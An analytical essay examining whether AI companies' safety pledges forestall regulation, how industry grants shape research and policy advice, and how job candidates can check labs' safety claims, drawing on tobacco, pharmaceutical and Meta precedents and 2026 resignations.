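The design is sensible and resembles the way banks check themselves, but it includes no consequence for failure. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, notes that the document has no legal weight, though Trump called it "morally binding". Trump also expected the companies to keep each other honest. "They're really going to be policing each other," he said, in Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Rivals do have some reason to expose each other's failures, but all six also shared a concern about a recent run of bad news about AI. The chemical companies King and Lenox studied show how companies can come to protect a shared reputation by managing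 appearances.

The accord's third layer added nothing new for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already committed to using independent evaluators.

People who think the accord is a substitute for law can point to its setting. Five weeks before elections, Eastland described it as an attempt to sidestep new government rules. In a Quinnipiac poll, more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI. Trump told reporters that the companies should police themselves. Nearly every leading American developer signed the accord, which comes close to the condition under which Malhotra and colleagues saw the strongest effect.

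The best evidence on the other side is the accord's own statement that "it may make sense to codify" the measures in law or regulation later. The administration's position had also changed, with the president now endorsing outside assessments that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had dismissed as "pseudoscience". A legislator who wants compulsory audits can cite the six signatures and ask which signatories now think audits are unworkable, which makes that common objection to a bill much harder to use.

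So far the accord has not stopped calls for law. Within weeks Anthropic was circulating its own federal bill, and by early December members of Congress had put forward three proposals that go well beyond the accord. But their sponsors already wanted regulation, and a voluntary scheme forestalls law by persuading undecided people that it is unnecessary. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, stood beside Trump and praised commitments that were "voluntary on behalf of the industry". The Speaker largely decides what the House votes on, so his satisfaction with the accord could be enough to delay a bill, but only until the Democrats take over in January.

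### What would show that a law was delayed

It would probably be misleading to compare places or topics where companies made promises with those where they did not, and see which got laws first. If Maxwell and colleagues are right, companies make promises where they most fear a law, so promises will tend to appear just before legislation. Voluntary programmes could then be associated with more legislation even if every one of them had delayed it.

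Tracing a single bill is slower but much more reliable. The investigator needs a bill that had a real chance of passing, a record of who supported it before the programme appeared, and evidence that someone with power over the bill changed course and gave the programme as a reason. That evidence may appear in committee analyses, veto messages or the sponsor's account of lost votes. An amendment that deletes a duty because "companies already do this" would be especially good evidence, because it links a particular promise to a particular missing rule. The investigator would still have to rule out other common reasons bills fail, such as lobbying, a crowded calendar or a governor with other concerns.

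Documents from inside a company could show that it hoped for this result, but not that the plan worked.

The veto of SB 1047 is the obvious case to cite as evidence that voluntary safety measures forestall law, but it doesn't establish that they do. Companies argued that the science was too young, but this was only one of their arguments against the bill, and nothing in the record shows how much it, or any safety programme, contributed to Newsom's veto. California passed SB 53 the following year, so even if safety programmes were entirely responsible for the veto, they delayed the state's first frontier AI law by about a year.

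The content of the law may have changed more than its date. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans, which the leading companies were already doing voluntarily. This can be read as a success, because those companies can no longer drop the practice and the laggards had to catch up. It can also be read as a subtler kind of forestalling, in which companies get a law they already comply with instead of one that would have required them to change. One way to tell is to list the duties that legislators removed between the two bills and check whether companies had offered a voluntary version of each. Outside audits would be a good place to start, since several companies have offered those voluntarily.

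## Whether company grants shape research and expert advice

Legislators who can't judge a company's safety claims themselves usually ask researchers, and many researchers have taken money from the companies they study. In several fields, sponsored studies favour the sponsor more often than independent ones do, which scholars call the funding effect. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for AI safety, so an investigator has to use evidence from industries with longer records to work out how a particular grant could influence the research.

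### The tobacco industry's research council

In 1952 Reader's Digest reported on studies linking smoking to lung cancer. Two years later, the tobacco companies ran "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with the people who protect public health. They also set up a committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, to fund independent scientists. By 1986 the council had provided more than $130 million in support for research that produced nearly 2,600 scientific papers.

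*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compares tobacco companies with technology companies, reports that the tobacco industry's figures for its research funding were true. But most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers usually chose the projects, and they turned down proposals that acknowledged that nicotine was addictive or smoking dangerous. They looked for work that might blame lung cancer on something else, such as keeping birds as pets. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that the industry's research council had supported.

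The council had distinguished scientists on its advisory board and paid for plenty of sound research, so an outsider in 1986 would have struggled to fault it. Its purpose became clear only when lawsuits brought out internal documents. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that technology companies have the same intentions, but they argue that industry money distorts research whether or not anyone means it to.

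### How much sponsorship changes results

The best measurements come from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review led by Andreas Lundh, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If 60% of other trials found that a drug worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean about 76% of sponsored trials did.

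The sponsored studies did as well as the others on the usual checks of method, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often, so someone who checks only whether a trial followed good procedure will miss the bias. Part of the gap may be innocent, because companies tend to pay for trials of products they already expect to work.

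Studies of harm are a closer comparison for AI safety, but the evidence on how sponsorship affects them is much weaker. Cochrane found only four papers on harms, with a risk ratio of 1.37 and a plausible range from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsorship might make findings of harm more or less common, or have no effect on them.

The effect looks larger in nutrition. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable result were four to eight times higher when the manufacturer paid for the study. If half of the independent studies were favourable, 80% to 89% of the sponsored ones would be. Among intervention trials, such as those that tested a drink on people, none of the 16 funded solely by industry had an unfavourable result, compared with 7 of the other 19.

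### Choice of questions

A company can influence a field without interfering in any study, by choosing whom to fund. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how drug companies funded heart researchers whose methods tended to show that certain drugs were safe and effective. The funding often made those scientists prominent, though each of them could have been entirely honest. Coca-Cola funded research on how inactivity causes obesity. Inactivity is a real cause, but focusing on it suited a company that sells sugary drinks.

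*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. About 49% had an author who, in the previous three to five years, had received funding from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, worked for one of them, or had a co-author who did. These ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, about average in research on mental health, and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. This fits the suspicion that company money draws attention towards users and away from product design, but the study cannot show that the money caused the difference.

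Abdalla and Abdalla counted the professors in four leading computer science departments (MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto) who had ever received an award or grant from any of 14 large technology companies.

| Professors | Total | Funding history known | Funded by a listed company | Share of those known | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 149 | 77 | 52% | 29% |
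| Work on AI | 135 | 83 | 48 | 58% | 36% |
| Have published on AI ethics | 49 | 33 | 19 | 58% | 39% |

The last column gives minimum figures, because it counts everyone with an unknown history as unfunded. When Abdalla and Abdalla also included past jobs and student fellowships, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers with known histories had a financial tie.

These numbers show that company money is common at elite universities, but not that companies singled out ethics researchers, who were no more likely to have received a grant than AI researchers in general. One small award long ago counts as much as ten years of support, and the data end in 2020.

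To investigate a particular programme, one can list the questions whose answers could hurt the company and count how many funded projects address them. Companies rarely publish rejected proposals, but unsuccessful applicants can say what they proposed.

### Withheld data

A company can limit the research it funds by withholding its data. This is the easiest problem to see, because companies often announce it. Facebook's *Announcing the winners of the Instagram Research Awards for Social Technologies* (2018) promised research on well-being and added, "No Instagram data will be provided to award recipients." Facebook's *Integrity Foundational Research Awards* offered unrestricted gifts so that researchers could work independently, again without its data. Recipients were free to publish whatever they found, but without that data they could not see what the company knew.

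Researchers may not be able to trust data even when a company shares it. In the Social Science One programme, academics waited almost two years for Facebook's data. They had produced several papers before it emerged that the dataset was missing nearly half of the users. Bak-Coleman and O'Connor found no sign that Facebook had done this on purpose. But the researchers had no other source to check the data against, so they could not have caught the error themselves.

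Meta is giving four laboratories data on teenage users through the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit. The laboratories are not allowed to ask what content the teenagers saw. Meta's own researchers had found that content related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image issues saw, compared with 3.3% for others. Teenagers' privacy is a good reason to withhold individual posts, but a weaker reason to withhold totals for each kind of content, which Meta had evidently already calculated.

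An investigator should ask whether the grantee could answer the research question without the company's records. A grantee surveying attitudes to chatbots probably could, but one studying what a chatbot tells people in distress probably couldn't.

### Control over publication

A sponsor that holds the data can shape a study before anyone writes it up. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials that *The Lancet* published in 2008 and 2009. Academic authors had entered the data independently of the sponsor in only one.

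The clearest look inside a technology company comes from the District of Columbia's lawsuit against Meta. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams ordered Meta to hand over four documents, according to the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. In them, Meta's researchers relayed lawyers' advice to "remove," "block" or "limit" parts of their work on teenagers because the work could increase the company's legal liability. According to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*, Meta did not dispute that the messages were real but called the advice routine and appropriate.

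Williams found only probable cause to believe that Meta had used the advice for misconduct, which is well short of proof. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce points out in *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce* (2026), which supports Meta, that two California courts rejected her view of the same documents in January 2026. One of them found that the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed, so Meta had destroyed nothing. Varona (2026) reported in *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row* that the District's highest court nevertheless left her order in place in July.

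In one of the California rulings, the court held that a lawyer's advice about the direction of future research, or whether to publish it, is confidential as long as nobody destroys evidence or hides it in litigation. A company can therefore legally let its lawyers steer its research, and outsiders usually won't find out.

The Meta documents were about employees, but an outside grantee has an agreement with the sponsor, and the investigator can ask to see it. The important clauses are those that let the sponsor review, delay or approve a draft. If the grantee works at a public university, a public records request may produce the agreement even if neither side wants to share it.

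### Selective publicity

A company can choose to publish only favorable findings without falsifying any of them. Meta has published research concluding that Facebook helps grieving people, improves longevity and gets people to vote. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues accept that these findings may well be true. But they know of no paper in which Facebook reports a failed measure against hate speech, although the company has surely tried some that failed.

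The grants can also become publicity. Meta's *Announcing the recipients of Instagram Research Awards on Safety and Community Health* (December 2021) described several years of funding for outside research on well-being and polarisation as part of the company's effort to improve its products.

In the 2026 study, papers with industry ties also received about twice as much attention as independent ones, including more academic citations, news coverage and references in policy documents. Company publicity may explain some of the difference, but so may better data or more famous authors.

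Companies can also try to reduce a critic's influence. *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Meta set an internal goal to "get the academic community to disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who links social media to worse mental health. Independent scholars also disagree with Haidt. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes the evidence on harm as still inconclusive, with randomised trials tending to find small, conflicting or no effects. When an academic criticises someone like Haidt, it helps to check whether the company paid for or encouraged the criticism, while still judging the argument on its merits.

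An investigator can compare the company's announcements with everything its grantees published. If a programme funded twenty projects and the company talks about three, the investigator should read the other seventeen.

### Experts who advise lawmakers

The strongest evidence that grants affect policy advice comes from American regulation. Federal agencies must publish most proposed rules, invite comments and consider them. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of grants from the charitable foundations of large companies. They compared each pair of company and nonprofit with itself at other times, so that a lasting shared interest in the same subjects would not distort the result.

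Nonprofits were 76% more likely to comment on a rule that a company had also commented on if the company had donated to them in the preceding year. About 10% of an average company's comments were on rules where a recent grantee had commented too. Grantees' comments were closer in wording to the company's than other comments on the same rule were, and closest just after a donation. When a recent grantee had commented, the agency's explanation of the final rule resembled the company's comment more closely.

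Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Nonprofits may change what they say in return for money, or companies may fund nonprofits that already agree with them at that moment. The data can't fully separate the two. But the second explanation requires companies to be very good at spotting temporary agreement, since the same nonprofit sounded more like its donor after a gift than at other times. Even if no one changed their mind, the agency would be misled if it didn't know about the money, because it would take the company and the nonprofit for independent voices.

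Sometimes a recipient's position visibly changes after a grant. An association of children's dentists had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay. After the Coca-Cola Foundation gave it $1 million, the association described the evidence as "unclear". But company money doesn't turn every recipient into an ally. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental campaign group, commented on 816 rules, more than any other grantee.

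Most corporate charity probably has no political purpose. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that 6.3% of it may be politically motivated. That was still about two and a half times what companies' political action committees gave each year.

The economists traced the money through a public tax form on which American foundations must list every grant above $5,000. The form does not list gifts made directly by a company or its executives, so this method would miss OpenAI's mental health grants, which came from the company. Some members of OpenAI's child-safety coalition did not know who was funding it, so they could not have told a legislator.

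Some of the experts who advise on AI policy are company insiders. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined a prominent article that called for more evidence before governments pass far-reaching rules. The article did not disclose that five of its 17 authors were affiliated with for-profit companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded AI or data companies. Their argument might still be right, and anyone could look up their jobs, but a busy legislator would probably read the article as independent advice from academics.

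Companies recognise that funding can influence research when that influence works against them. Google once questioned a critical group's work because Oracle, a competitor, funded the group.

### What small grants do to scientists

In 2019 Instagram invited proposals on well-being and safety, and Facebook offered up to $50,000 for projects of up to a year. Matias and Epps report that six scientists received grants of that size. The six grants together were worth less than half of one median research grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health.

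Matias and Epps argue that grants this small do harm, because underfunded studies "inevitably produce inconclusive results" and other researchers then have to clear up the confusion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that heavy chatbot use doubled the yearly risk of a mental health crisis from 1% to 2%. A study would need about 2,300 heavy users and 2,300 other people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $100 per participant, a $50,000 grant would pay for 500 people in total. On average, about five of the heavy users and two or three of the others would have a crisis, and the study would have only about one chance in seven of finding a statistically significant difference.

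So most such studies would report no significant effect even though the risk had doubled, and the company would not need to interfere with any of them to get that result.

"Inevitably" is too strong, though, because some questions need only a small study. Ten studies of 500 people would also be large enough if they all measured the same thing and someone combined the results. So it matters whether a company's programme requires common measures or lets grantees choose their own.

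The delay matters because products change quickly. Matias made a related argument in *Science* with Amy Orben of the University of Cambridge. According to the university, they describe research on digital harms as stuck in a "failing cycle", too slow for governments to hold companies to account. *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) begins with the inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl. The inquest partly blamed online content, while scientists were still debating whether such technologies cause harm.

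Matias and Epps also think that scientists who take the money lose credibility as witnesses. In their research, grieving families refused to speak to anyone funded by the companies they blamed. A court or committee would also question the integrity of a witness whose research the industry had funded. If a $5,000 grant disqualifies a critic, the company benefits greatly at little cost.

For *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) surveyed economists and the American public and randomly varied what respondents learned about the researchers behind economics papers. Learning of a conflict of interest reduced trust in a paper's findings by 28% on average. Chicago Booth's *Conflicts of Interest Erode Trust in Research* reports that trust fell by about half if the company supplying the data had the right to review the results, but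 rose by 12% if the company had waived that right.

Matias and Epps are less persuasive about Meta's motives in 2019. Citing Judge Williams's order, they write that Meta's leaders were pressuring its researchers to limit the company's liability while it promoted the grants. The documents in that order date from November 2022 to July 2023, at least three years after the call for proposals. The order shows that Meta's lawyers tried to influence research on teenagers, but it doesn't show that they were doing so when Instagram made the grants.

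Their claim that such grants work "every time" also goes beyond their evidence. They identify no bill that legislators dropped because of a grant.

### The case for taking the money

Researchers who refuse every company grant may have to give up their subject. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) finds that research on language models increasingly relies on data and computing power, which makes universities dependent on companies. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that critical work is nearly impossible unless companies open up systems that they protect as trade secrets. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues also do not want to separate academics from companies completely, noting that collaboration gives academics data they couldn't otherwise get and helps put their findings into practice.

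Refusing a company grant also has a downside for everyone else, because if the most independent researchers turn it down, the company will probably give it to someone less independent.

Sponsors also publish unfavourable results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* counted 409 industry-sponsored trials, of which 364 favoured the sponsor's product and 45 did not. When industry was the only funder, 92% of trials were favourable, compared with 80% when it shared funding with others. Shared funding may reduce bias, but the difference may also arise because companies choose to fund trials of their most promising products alone.

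Meta's project with academics on the 2020 US election is an example from social media. One of its papers reported a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who stopped using the platform, an unwelcome finding for a company accused of swaying elections. The probability of seeing a result like this by chance was 1.5% before the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested. After the adjustment, the equivalent figure was 7.6%, so they called the result not significant.

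That adjustment was sound practice. But Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues point out that Meta had accepted a looser threshold of 10% in an earlier study of Facebook's benefits. By that standard, the platform had changed votes. Critics could make this argument because the paper had published both numbers, so the example counts both for and against the collaboration.

### Terms that protect independence

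The right to publish without the sponsor's approval is the most important term in a grant agreement, and the trust experiment suggests that a researcher gains credibility by advertising it. Even if the sponsor honors that right, a researcher who hopes for a second grant may soften the first paper, and one with disappointing results may never write them up. The right also does little for a researcher who has no data, as with Facebook's unrestricted gifts. A better agreement would require publication by a fixed date whatever the result.

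Data access fails if the data are late, incomplete or impossible to check. It can also come with conditions that outlast the project. X told some researchers to delete all the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. A strong agreement lets an independent auditor compare the shared data with the company's records and lets researchers keep a copy so that others can check their work.

An arm's-length funder chooses the projects instead of the company. In 2019 the Social Science Research Council and Social Science One ran the selection of some 60 researchers to study social media and elections, according to Firstpost's *Facebook announces research grant for studying impact of social media on elections*. But the same programme produced the faulty dataset, because Facebook still controlled the data. The funder may also become less independent over time.

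Meta gave up less control in the 2020 election project. The two academic leads already had ties to the company, and every experiment needed Meta's approval. The project's outside observer called this "independence by permission". The researchers registered their plans in advance, a step meant to prevent changes made to suit the results. But during the study period Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which the researchers did not disclose in the published work. Advance registration needs to cover what the company does to its product as well as what the researchers do with the data.

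Disclosure is the easiest protection to adopt and perhaps the weakest. In the 2026 study, 49% of the papers had an industry tie, but only 20% contained any sign of one. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the journals' rules appeared to cover. Among papers handled by academic editors, about a third had an editor with recent ties, and none of the published papers mentioned this. Some scientists probably think an old grant or a shared paper doesn't matter. But they also have a reason to stay quiet, because disclosure makes people trust even an honest researcher less, and nondisclosure usually has no consequences.

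Public records are a poor way to check what people declare about company funding. When Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues compared them with editors' CVs, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Before a hearing, a legislative committee can do better by asking each expert witness for a list of company funding, jobs and data access over the previous five years, and a full CV to check it against.

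## Checking safety claims made to recruits

A company's safety work can also help it hire. Few people can build a frontier model, and many of those who can worry about what the models might do. The writer Jasmine Sun thinks this scarcity gives researchers' personal beliefs unusual influence over how the technology develops, according to Qureshi's summary of an interview by the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. Delaney and colleagues expect companies with better reputations for safety to attract the best talent more easily.

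Jacob Coxon, a mathematician, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. But he spent nearly all his time at Anthropic making its models more capable. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from huge amounts of text, and moved to safety research only a week before he resigned in September.

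A company's reputation for safety may be deserved, but its safety team also attracts applicants to its other teams, so a candidate has to ask whether the job on offer is a safety job.

Career advisers can blur the difference between safety jobs and other jobs at AI companies. One critic complained to 80,000 Hours that its job board listed IT support and general software engineering posts at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety. 80,000 Hours had described the jobs on the board as handpicked to help with the world's most pressing problems. It removed one post the critic had named. The complaint is old and may no longer describe the board, but a candidate should still check the job description and not rely on the category.

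### What a good cause does to pay and applications

Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, tested whether people accept less money from an employer that seems to do good. She posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do tiny tasks for small payments, and offered a one-minute job interpreting an image. Some workers first read about the company's charitable giving. All the workers then marked which payments they would accept, in one-cent steps up to 30 cents. Burbano then picked the payment at random and gave the job only to workers who had said they would accept it, so nobody gained by overstating the minimum they would accept.

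Among 434 workers, those who had read about the charity would accept 14.0 cents on average, 11% less than the others' 15.8 cents, though the difference was only marginally significant. The effect was much clearer among workers with perfect ratings from past employers. Without the message, these workers wanted about 7 cents more than everyone else, and the message reduced that premium by about 6 cents.

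In a second experiment, a real start-up advertised data-entry jobs on Elance, a site for freelancers. Some applicants read that the company wanted to have "a positive impact on the broader community and on the environment". Their bids averaged $73, compared with $131 for the other applicants. Only 79 people bid, and a few very high bids explain part of the gap. The gap fell from $57 to $33 or $28, depending on the method, once Burbano excluded extreme bids and allowed for differences between the bidders.

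The start-up's message cost it nothing and described the company's goals without mentioning anything it had done, but people still asked for less money.

Burbano also surveyed the Mechanical Turk workers about the charity. Those who took it as a sign that the employer would treat them well asked for less pay. A good cause may therefore reassure applicants about things that have little to do with it.

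Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) studied who applies for jobs in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*. They set up a data-entry firm and advertised on Craigslist in 12 American cities. More than 1,100 people replied, and each received an email offering either $11 or $15 an hour. About half of the emails contained four extra sentences, which truthfully said that some clients were charities and that the firm charged them only what the work cost.

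| Share who applied | $11 an hour | $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary email | 30.1% | 40.8% |
| Email mentioning the charities | 38.2% | 49.4% |

The four sentences raised applications by about 24%, while an extra $4 an hour raised them by about 32%. The firm then hired 170 people. Hedblom and colleagues estimate that the workers who had read about the charities spent 15% less time on each item and were slightly more accurate. They calculate that better recruits alone would make it profitable for a firm with more than 411 such workers to spend $1 million a year on good causes.

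A good cause can also make staff behave worse. *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (List and Momeni, 2021) found that, among more than 3,000 people hired for data entry, 20% more shirked when the firm introduced a social-responsibility programme. List and Momeni suspect "moral licensing", in which people who feel they are doing good in one way excuse themselves in another. Staff who see their employer as the responsible one might likewise check their own work less carefully, although data entry is very different from AI research.

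These experiments are a poor guide to the size of any effect at an AI company. An AI researcher compares offers worth far more, may stay for years, and can usually ask a friend inside whether the claims are true. The employers in the experiments also advertised good deeds separate from their main work, while an AI company says that it makes a dangerous product more safely. The experiments do show that a message can attract better applicants, and perhaps ones who will accept lower pay, before they can check whether it is true.

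### Goodwill and talent

In an early online discussion of safetywashing, one commenter doubted that companies had much reason to fake work on extinction risk, because most people found the subject strange and other gestures would buy more goodwill for less money. Another commenter replied that many people with machine-learning talent did take the subject seriously.

A safety programme that looks too expensive as publicity could still pay for itself by helping a company recruit, because researchers are so expensive. In an invented example, a company that employs 1,000 researchers at $1 million a year each would save $30 million a year if its safety reputation let it pay them 3% less. That is well above the roughly $18 million that OpenAI pledged to outside research over a year.

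The first commenter's premise is also weaker now. Mowshowitz quotes figures from the pollster David Shor, who reported in September 2026 that 64% of voters thought AI could well threaten humanity's survival, though they ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues. Work on extreme risks now earns some public goodwill too, so it is weaker evidence of sincerity than it used to be.

People who join a company because they worry about AI may object, organise or resign if it disappoints them. They would cause more trouble for an insincere company than for a sincere one, so hiring many of them and giving them real work is some evidence that a company is sincere.

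### Why people leave

Several safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, including Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. That May, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit papers required departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign. Sam Altman said that he hadn't known about the threat to people's equity and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former staff from their promises.

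The workers in Burbano's study took an employer's support for a good cause as a sign that it would treat them fairly. OpenAI's exit terms show that this inference can be badly wrong. The terms also make it hard to interpret the silence of anyone who left the company before May 2024.

Staff left Anthropic over similar worries in 2026. Mrinank Sharma, its head of safeguards research, resigned on 9 February with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", according to MyPrivacy.blog's *The AI Safety Exodus*. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reported that Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

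Coxon's resignation on 8 September drew far more attention. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that its shares vest after six, so he left with none of them. Giving them up is a costly signal, but he kept his shares in OpenAI. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reported that when a Stanford professor asked him why, he called them "blood money" and said that he liked money. Some supporters of faster AI development see his exit as part of a coordinated push for rules that favour the biggest companies. Coxon told the Hindustan Times that he decided alone and then asked friends and safety advocates for advice.

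His resignation is weak evidence that Anthropic's safety work is a sham. He told Mills that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety, but feared that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that he called the work inadequate for the pressure it was under, but never fake. He later said he wasn't sure he was right to leave, because he might have achieved more by staying to do safety research.

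Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and stayed at the company. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) for superintelligence. A recruit can learn more from that post than from a careers page, because Hubinger admitted something unflattering about his employer. The post also shows that some Anthropic staff speak freely, even though Mowshowitz describes pressure on them to keep quiet.

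The number of people who resign over safety is a poor basis for ranking companies, because a company that never hired worried people would have no such resignations. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, a Polish report that draws on the Wall Street Journal, describes Coxon as one of the first to leave Anthropic because of AI's risks, while several people had already left OpenAI and other companies for that reason. This is a mild point in Anthropic's favour.

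### When staff take a position on law

In September 2024 more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, wrote to Governor Newsom in a personal capacity to support SB 1047. OpenAI's staff were contradicting a letter that their employer had sent to Sacramento the month before. Signing was easier for people at Anthropic and xAI, since Anthropic had leaned towards the bill and Elon Musk had endorsed it. Former employees also risked less than current ones, so the total overstates how many people defied their employer.

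A much larger letter in July 2026 is weaker evidence of employees' independence. More than 1,000 employees asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anthropic endorsed the letter on X (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). Employees who signed alongside their chief executive were not breaking with their company. The signatories also asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, but not for any particular law.

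Private pressure from staff may matter more. After Coxon resigned, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google talked in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and some urged their executives to pause development, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Some researchers had also formed groups such as the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to press for stronger safeguards. Within days Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with him.

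Coxon thinks the companies "only give lip service to slowing down" to avoid a mass exodus of staff. If he is right, some public talk of safety is meant for employees. But OpenAI's pause in training after the Hugging Face break-in was more than lip service. Staff objections also seem to have helped persuade the Brockmans to drop their second gift to Leading the Future.

### Whether to take the job

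People who favour joining argue that insiders can steer the work and see problems that outsiders can't. In one debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a participant defended even jobs with little power, arguing that engineers might take safety more seriously if they ate lunch every day with somebody who worried about it. The participant added that insiders could leave a written record of their concerns and would already be in place if the company's internal politics changed.

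Their opponent answered that safety staff make a company look responsible, which helps it recruit more idealists and fend off stricter rules. Talented recruits also speed up product development. The opponent thought the argument depended on whether insiders would speak out about bad practices, and that people who weren't already doing so were unlikely to start.

The events of 2026 partly resolve that doubt, because staff did speak out and legislators listened. Mowshowitz quotes an account of a Washington meeting that Nate Soares, a prominent campaigner on extinction risk, had planned with one member of Congress. About six members came and asked him what to do. But OpenAI's hacking incident had also alarmed them, and Coxon had to resign before most people heard what his colleagues were saying in private.

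People often give a suspiciously convenient reason for joining an AI company, which is that nobody else will act responsibly. RMF24 reports that Coxon described people at Anthropic as believing this, and concluding that they must build the technology themselves despite the risk. Researchers at any company can say the same about its rivals. They may also have other motives. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* lists both the hope of improving the outcome and the wish for a financial stake in case of massive disruption.

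The case for joining is strongest for a senior safety researcher with a say over releases, and weakest for an engineer who joins a pretraining team because the company has a good safety team. Senior people also lend the company the most credibility, so it matters most whether they have real authority. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee on 9 September, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies build it without better alignment. If the committee can stop a release, his appointment could be one of the more useful things OpenAI has done for safety. If it can only advise, OpenAI benefits from his reputation while giving up little control over its releases.

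### What to check before signing

A candidate has the most bargaining power between receiving an offer and accepting it, and should first get the company's promises in writing: what the job is, how much of it is safety work and who may move the employee to another team. OpenAI reportedly failed to give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised, so a candidate should want any promise of resources to include an amount, a period and a way to check that the company has kept it. Many companies will refuse to put this in a contract, but an email from the hiring manager is better than a spoken promise.

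The candidate should then ask how many people work on safety and what the company counts as safety, because the term can cover both a team that filters spam and a team that studies deception. It also helps to know how much computing the team received last quarter, whom its leader reports to, and whether that person is also responsible for the release date. Former team members are the best source on this, and they are easy to find because researchers list their employers on their papers.

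The most telling question a candidate can ask is which release the safety team has delayed or changed, and what the company gave up as a result. The company may have to keep the details confidential, but it should be able to outline one case. By pausing training, OpenAI showed that it will stop work after an accident. A candidate should look for a case in which the team's own tests stopped something before any accident.

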